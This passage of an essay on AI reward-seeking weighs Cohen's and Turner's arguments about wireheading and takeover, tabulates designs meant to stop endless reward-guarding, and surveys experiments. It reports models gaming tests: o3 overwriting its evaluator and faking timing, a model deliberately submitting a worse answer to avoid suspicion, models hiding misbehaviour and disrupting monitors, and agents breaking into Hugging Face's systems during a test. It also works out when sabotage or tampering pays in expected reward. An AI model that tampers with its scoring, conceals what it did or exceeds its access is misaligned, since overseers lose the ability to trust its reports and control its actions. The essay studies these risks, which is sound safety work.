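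Simulations could have the same effect sooner. Suppose the AI assigns probability p to being in a simulation whose operator gives a reward of 1 for sabotage and 0 for cooperation. Outside the simulation, the developers give 1 for cooperation, and sabotage has an even chance of going unnoticed and also getting 1. The expected reward is 1 − p for cooperation and p + 0.5(1 − p) for sabotage, so sabotage is better for the AI once p exceeds one third. Capping the reward or limiting the AI's horizon to a single task doesn't help, because the operator can reward sabotage within both limits.

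Redwood Research proposes limiting the spillway motive to scoring functions that the developers have sanctioned. The AI would then place no value on reward from the simulation's operator, and p would drop out of the comparison. It is difficult to train this motive rather than a general desire for reward, since the two look the same whenever all reward comes from the developers. One suggestion is to alter the logged reward for some tasks afterwards, without letting the change affect later training, so that training favours motives that ignore such changes. This might teach an AI to disregard edited records, but it is less clear that it would teach the AI to disregard reward from a simulator, which could look exactly like the developers' own.

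The table lists the premise behind endless activity that each design is meant to remove, and the main way the activity could return.

| Proposal | Premise it removes | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | The agent still has future reward to protect | It may break the clock that ends the period, or develop longer-term motives |
| Satisficing | The agent looks for the best plan | Drastic plans are also good enough, including building or becoming a maximiser |
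| Quantilizing | The agent always takes the highest-scoring plan | It keeps acting, and the cost bound weakens with repeated choices or a poor model of human behaviour |
| Impact or resource penalty | Further action costs the agent nothing | A helper, a bad baseline or a penalty outside the planner can defeat it |
| Shutdown as the goal | The planner keeps running | The agent may leave helpers behind to keep it off, or threaten people to get itself switched off |
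| Satiation | Taking control offers more than doing nothing | The agent may have other wants, distrust the developers or be almost sure of winning |
| Spillway motive | The agent has a stored reward that it could lose | It must believe the developers and ignore rewards from anyone else |

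## Whether trained systems fit the argument

The warehouse agent values the number in its register because its designers wrote that preference into its planner. Developers of language models don't write in a preference for high scores. Their training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but they can only infer from a model's behaviour whether it has acquired that preference. If it hasn't, it may have no reason to take control of its reward or to guard it afterwards.

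### Telling the signal from what it stands for

Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent may come to value the reward signal itself, even though its designers meant the signal to convey information about something else. Suppose the warehouse agent has no fixed goal and must infer one from its rewards. After a year of sorting, its experience fits two hypotheses equally well. The goal could be full bins, which the number in the register measures, or it could be a high number in the register. Another day of honest sorting won't show which hypothesis is right, because the number has always risen and fallen with the contents of the bins.

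The agent could find out by hanging the photograph over the camera for an evening. It should get no reward if the goal is full bins, because the real bins are empty, but a 1 if the goal is a high number. It gets a 1. The designers would protest that this reading was false, but the agent learns about its goal only from the rewards it receives, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was what mattered.

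The agent doesn't need to be confident in that idea to try the photograph. Suppose the trial takes a day. With a discount factor of 0.99, honest sorting is worth 80 and a permanent photograph is worth 100. If full bins are the goal, the agent loses a day's reward of 0.8. If a high number is the goal, it gains 20. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the agent's probability that a high number is the goal exceeds 0.8/20.8, or about 4%. With a discount factor of 0.999, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. An agent that counted only today's reward would have to be more than 80% sure.

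Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. One is that such a trial sacrifices little reward, which is why Cohen sees short horizons as a promising way out. Another is that the agent isn't strongly biased against the physical explanation of its reward. Cohen expects this to fail for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, since "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory than one that includes a planet, a computer and a memory cell. An agent that does useful work in the real world already needs a model of computers and memory cells, so the physical explanation adds little complexity. Cohen's personal estimate, about agents nobody has built, is a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of very advanced agents, a figure meant to err on the optimistic side.

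### What reward does to a network

Turner, who proved the results on power-seeking, thinks training will usually produce something else. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022, published under the name TurnTrout) describes someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action. Those computations were about rubbish, so the robot becomes more inclined to notice rubbish, pick it up and put it away.

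Later the robot learns that the button changes how it thinks. It could press the button itself, but this would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. That is a bad result by its current goals, so it leaves the button alone. The realistic agent refuses to edit its utility function for the same reason. Turner also claims that training would give the robot a goal like tidying in the first place.

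Turner argues that keeping the networks that score highest need not produce networks that aim for a high score, just as evolution selected animals for spreading their genes without producing animals that care about doing so. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever comes with the reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours seeking red objects just as strongly as seeking reward.

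Some learning algorithms provably arrive at the behaviour with the highest reward, which would include wireheading if that were possible. Turner replies that the proofs assume the agent explores far more than any real machine could, since an agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

Turner limits the argument to a family of training methods that adjust the network directly, without giving it a separate model of the world to plan with. He thinks AIXI would certainly wirehead, but he doubts that trained systems resemble it. The limit may matter less than it seems, because a network trained this way could still learn to plan internally, and it could plan to get reward.

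Even a robot that cares only about tidying might take control of the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, suggested that it would do so to stop anyone from changing its values. He called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. An observer would find it hard to distinguish this robot from a reward maximiser guarding its register, because both would keep people out.

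### Learning an unfamiliar game

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must form ideas about what raises the score, test them, and act on the best. Cohen considers this the same as deliberately maximising reward. A chess program can win without reasoning about reward, but an agent that does well in a wide range of unfamiliar settings must be able to pursue reward on purpose. Once it has found that this strategy works in games, it should consider using it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

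The example is convincing about the agent's ability, but less so about what the agent would prefer outside the game. People who play a game for points don't usually open up the console to change their score. If the score rises only when the agent does the task, wanting the score gives an agent no advantage in training over wanting to do the task. It does give an advantage when the agent can get the score without doing the task, so a lot depends on how often that happens during training.

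Language models also raise a problem for Turner's original argument. In 2022, Turner assumed that a network starts reinforcement learning with no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on text that describes reinforcement learning and machines that crave reward. In a note added in 2025, Turner accepts that training could strengthen such thoughts. In a later post on the TurnTrout website, he rates direct pursuit of reward as more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model trained on text saying that smart AIs always want reward may behave that way. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce this behavior spontaneously.

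### Why most people don't wirehead

Both writers use humans as evidence. People learn partly from reward signals in the brain, they can understand how those signals work, and most of them don't devote their lives to triggering them. In Turner's explanation, people acquire other values through that learning, such as caring about dogs, and then see that they would stop looking after their dogs if they wireheaded. By this account, a trained AI could also come to resist wireheading.

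Cohen answers that people aren't pure reinforcement learners, because many of their desires are innate. Teenagers are attracted to other people before any romantic contact has rewarded them for it, so they can't have learned the attraction from reward. If evolution built many of our goals directly into the brain, we shouldn't expect people to pursue reward at all costs. Cohen also suspects that evolution has made some of the obvious shortcuts to reward unappealing. For example, we find it disgusting and pointless to chew food and spit it out when we're full. Tomasik's suggestion that selection makes common drugs less rewarding would fit this account.

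Turner and Pope had argued that genes could hardly give people innate goals about a concept like death, because the brain learns the concept for itself and stores it in an unpredictable place. Cohen accepts that this looks difficult, but says that genes evidently manage it for the concept of an attractive person. The example does seem to show that some human goals are innate, but it doesn't show that innate goals are what keep people from wireheading, which Cohen only suspects.

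Human behavior may also not clearly support either side. Some people do build their lives around a drug, and Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

A language model isn't a pure reinforcement learner either, because it learns from human text before anyone gives it a reward. That text could give it goals other than reward, which might protect it roughly as Cohen thinks instincts protect people. But the model also learns from that text what a reward is. I don't expect theory to settle which effect is stronger, so experiments matter.

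### Editing the reward code

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tried to lead the language model Claude in gradual steps towards modifying its own reward function. By Alex Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for the view that trained systems don't care to tamper. The result does suggest that this model had no strong urge to, although newer models have had far more reinforcement learning. The count also covers only tampering, not whether a model would then defend the edited reward. To test that, experimenters would have to threaten to change the reward back.

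Turner distinguishes this kind of tampering from specification gaming, his term for exploits such as writing a program that contains the answers to its tests. He says that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming.

Turner has also said what would prove him wrong. A published study would have to show that, in varied settings and more than 70% of the time, a system chooses getting more reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting more reward. The system would have to interfere with the reward signal itself, and the tendency would have to come from standard training rather than from instructions or demonstrations. This is a demanding but fair test of the claim that training produces reward maximisers. However, a system could meet these conditions and still do nothing to protect the reward afterwards.

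### Cheating on tests

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave programming and research tasks to OpenAI's model o3. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated. The code also disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed almost instantaneous. On another task, o3 replaced the function that evaluated its work with one that always reported success. That looks more like tampering than specification gaming, since the model changed the process that produced the score.

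An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On a second set, where it could read the whole scoring function, cheating was more than 43 times as common. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

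| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 70% and 80% is two runs, which is too few to tell whether any wording helped or hurt. But telling o3 not to cheat was far from enough to stop it.

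These runs can't show whether o3 would protect a reward because, as METR explains, a model receives no reward for its score on these tests. METR interprets the cheating as a habit that o3 learned in training, where cheating was rewarded, and carried over to similar tasks. Such a habit could lead a model to cheat to get a score without leading it to protect that score.

Newer models still cheat. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR normally estimates the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

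Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, but finds that they cheat in more sophisticated ways. When developers block one route, models often look for another. This persistence is relevant because an agent that gave up at the first obstacle would be unlikely to build defences. But these models were still trying to get a score, so their persistence doesn't show what they would do once they had one.

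METR also noted that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and OpenAI had told METR of attempts to get another copy of a model to hide evidence. Concealment can help a model keep its score, but it can also help it avoid retraining, or training may just have happened to reward it. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, and said it would worry more if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to evade detection.

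### When training pays for cheating

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased other misbehaviour, including deception, disrupting monitoring systems, and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

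The models that learned to cheat became more troublesome elsewhere, which is evidence against the idea that a machine becomes harmless once it finds an easy reward. It isn't evidence that the models were defending their reward, because a model might disrupt a monitor either to protect its score or because it had come to behave badly in general.

The more effective remedy, inoculation prompting, points towards the second explanation. Developers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. This didn't change the score the model got for cheating, but it reduced the misbehaviour that came with cheating. That misbehaviour therefore seems to depend partly on whether the model is breaking a rule when it cheats. Rogero cautions that the reasons are poorly understood and that the method has gaps.

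Africa and Ting's experiment comes closer to wireheading, because the models' own grades served as their reward. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, and the experimenters adjusted the model after every round. In a comparison condition, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from the true score. On summaries, models overrated themselves by about 0.55 in that condition and by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. So some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the rest came from using the grade as the reward.

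The two models behaved differently once high grades were available. Llama mostly abandoned its tasks, the closest result in these experiments to the idle machine that newcomers expect. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right. Africa and Ting observe that a model can collect reward from both its grades and the task.

Neither model needed to protect its grades, because the top grade was available in every round and nobody threatened to remove it. The models could only answer and grade. We therefore can't infer from Llama's neglect of its tasks whether it would have ignored a threat to its grades.

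### Siding with the grader

A model that seeks a good grade and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave alike when the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished between these motives by changing what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

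The researchers applied this to snapshots of o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the late snapshots were also more inclined to follow the grader's preferences on matters such as quotation mark style, though the strength of this trend varied between tests.

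In the same study, the researchers tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward hack. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar drift in a simpler setting, where a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as its capability training continued.

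These results are evidence against the idea that training leaves a model indifferent to how its graders judge it, but they don't establish that the model is a reward maximiser. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that treats approval as an end in itself from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining, but they can't tell the two apart with their method. The difference would matter a great deal after a successful takeover, because only a model that valued approval as an end in itself would still care about its score once nobody could retrain it.

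How long a model cares about its score also affects how much it would do to protect it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, meaning a single task from start to finish. Once the episode is over and the grade is final, such a model has nothing left to protect. It might guard its score for an hour during a long task, but it would have no reason to control a power station next year. Other models might want the training process to reinforce each of their actions, or might want developers to deploy them whatever their reward. A wish to stay deployed isn't a wish for reward, but it could last for years and would give a model much more to defend.

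A model may not have any lasting aim of this kind. Redwood Research uses "motivation" for any pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some result, and gives the example of a tendency to close brackets in code. A tendency to favour high grades could be just as local. If so, it would be easy to satisfy, as *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* notes, and it wouldn't by itself lead the model to plan a defence lasting years.

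### After the score

Two cases from 2026 come closer to showing a system acting to protect its score. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Like the warehouse agent that forged a 0.95 instead of a 1, the model gave up some of its score to lower the risk of losing all of it. But this was one incident, and the model took the precaution before submitting its answer, so it doesn't show what the model would have done with a grade already on record.

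The other case is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them, not to steal the answers. They already had answers that would probably have passed, but they kept working for days because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answers.

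This is the clearest real example of doubt about a reward leading to more action. An agent that simply sought reward would have submitted its answer and stopped. These agents behaved more like Bostrom's paperclip maker, which has probably succeeded but keeps looking for ways it might have failed. Unlike the paperclip maker, they had a specific reason for doubt, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

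Some details fit a reward maximiser poorly. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the others. An agent that valued only its own score would not have done this unless it expected to benefit in return. The activity wound down after many of the runs had ended, so nobody saw whether the agents would have stopped once they knew their answers had passed.

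No published experiment seems to have given a trained model a reward that it had already secured but could still lose, along with a way to protect it. In a simple test, a model could collect a score of 1 at every step, with a 5% chance per step of losing that score for good, or give up one step's score to remove the risk. With 20 steps left, collecting at every step yields about 12.8 on average, while removing the risk first yields 19. With two steps left, the values are 1.95 and 1. A model that maximizes its average total would remove the risk if it had eight or more steps left, and would otherwise just collect.

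A model that only had a habit of taking easy scores would probably take them in both cases. To test for the endless activity that Cohen and Hutter predict, the experimenters could then offer a series of free precautions, each slightly reducing a tiny remaining risk, and count how many the model took. They would also need a comparison in which the precautions had no effect, because a model might take them simply out of a habit of being thorough.

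The model might also realise that it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples, chosen for effect, of models that recognised a conflict between grader and user as a trap. One said it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Similarly, a model that wanted a high grade might leave its score unguarded because it expected the experimenters to mark it down for guarding it. The test might be harder to recognise if the model learned about the risk from invented documents, which is how Højmark and colleagues taught their models the graders' preferences.
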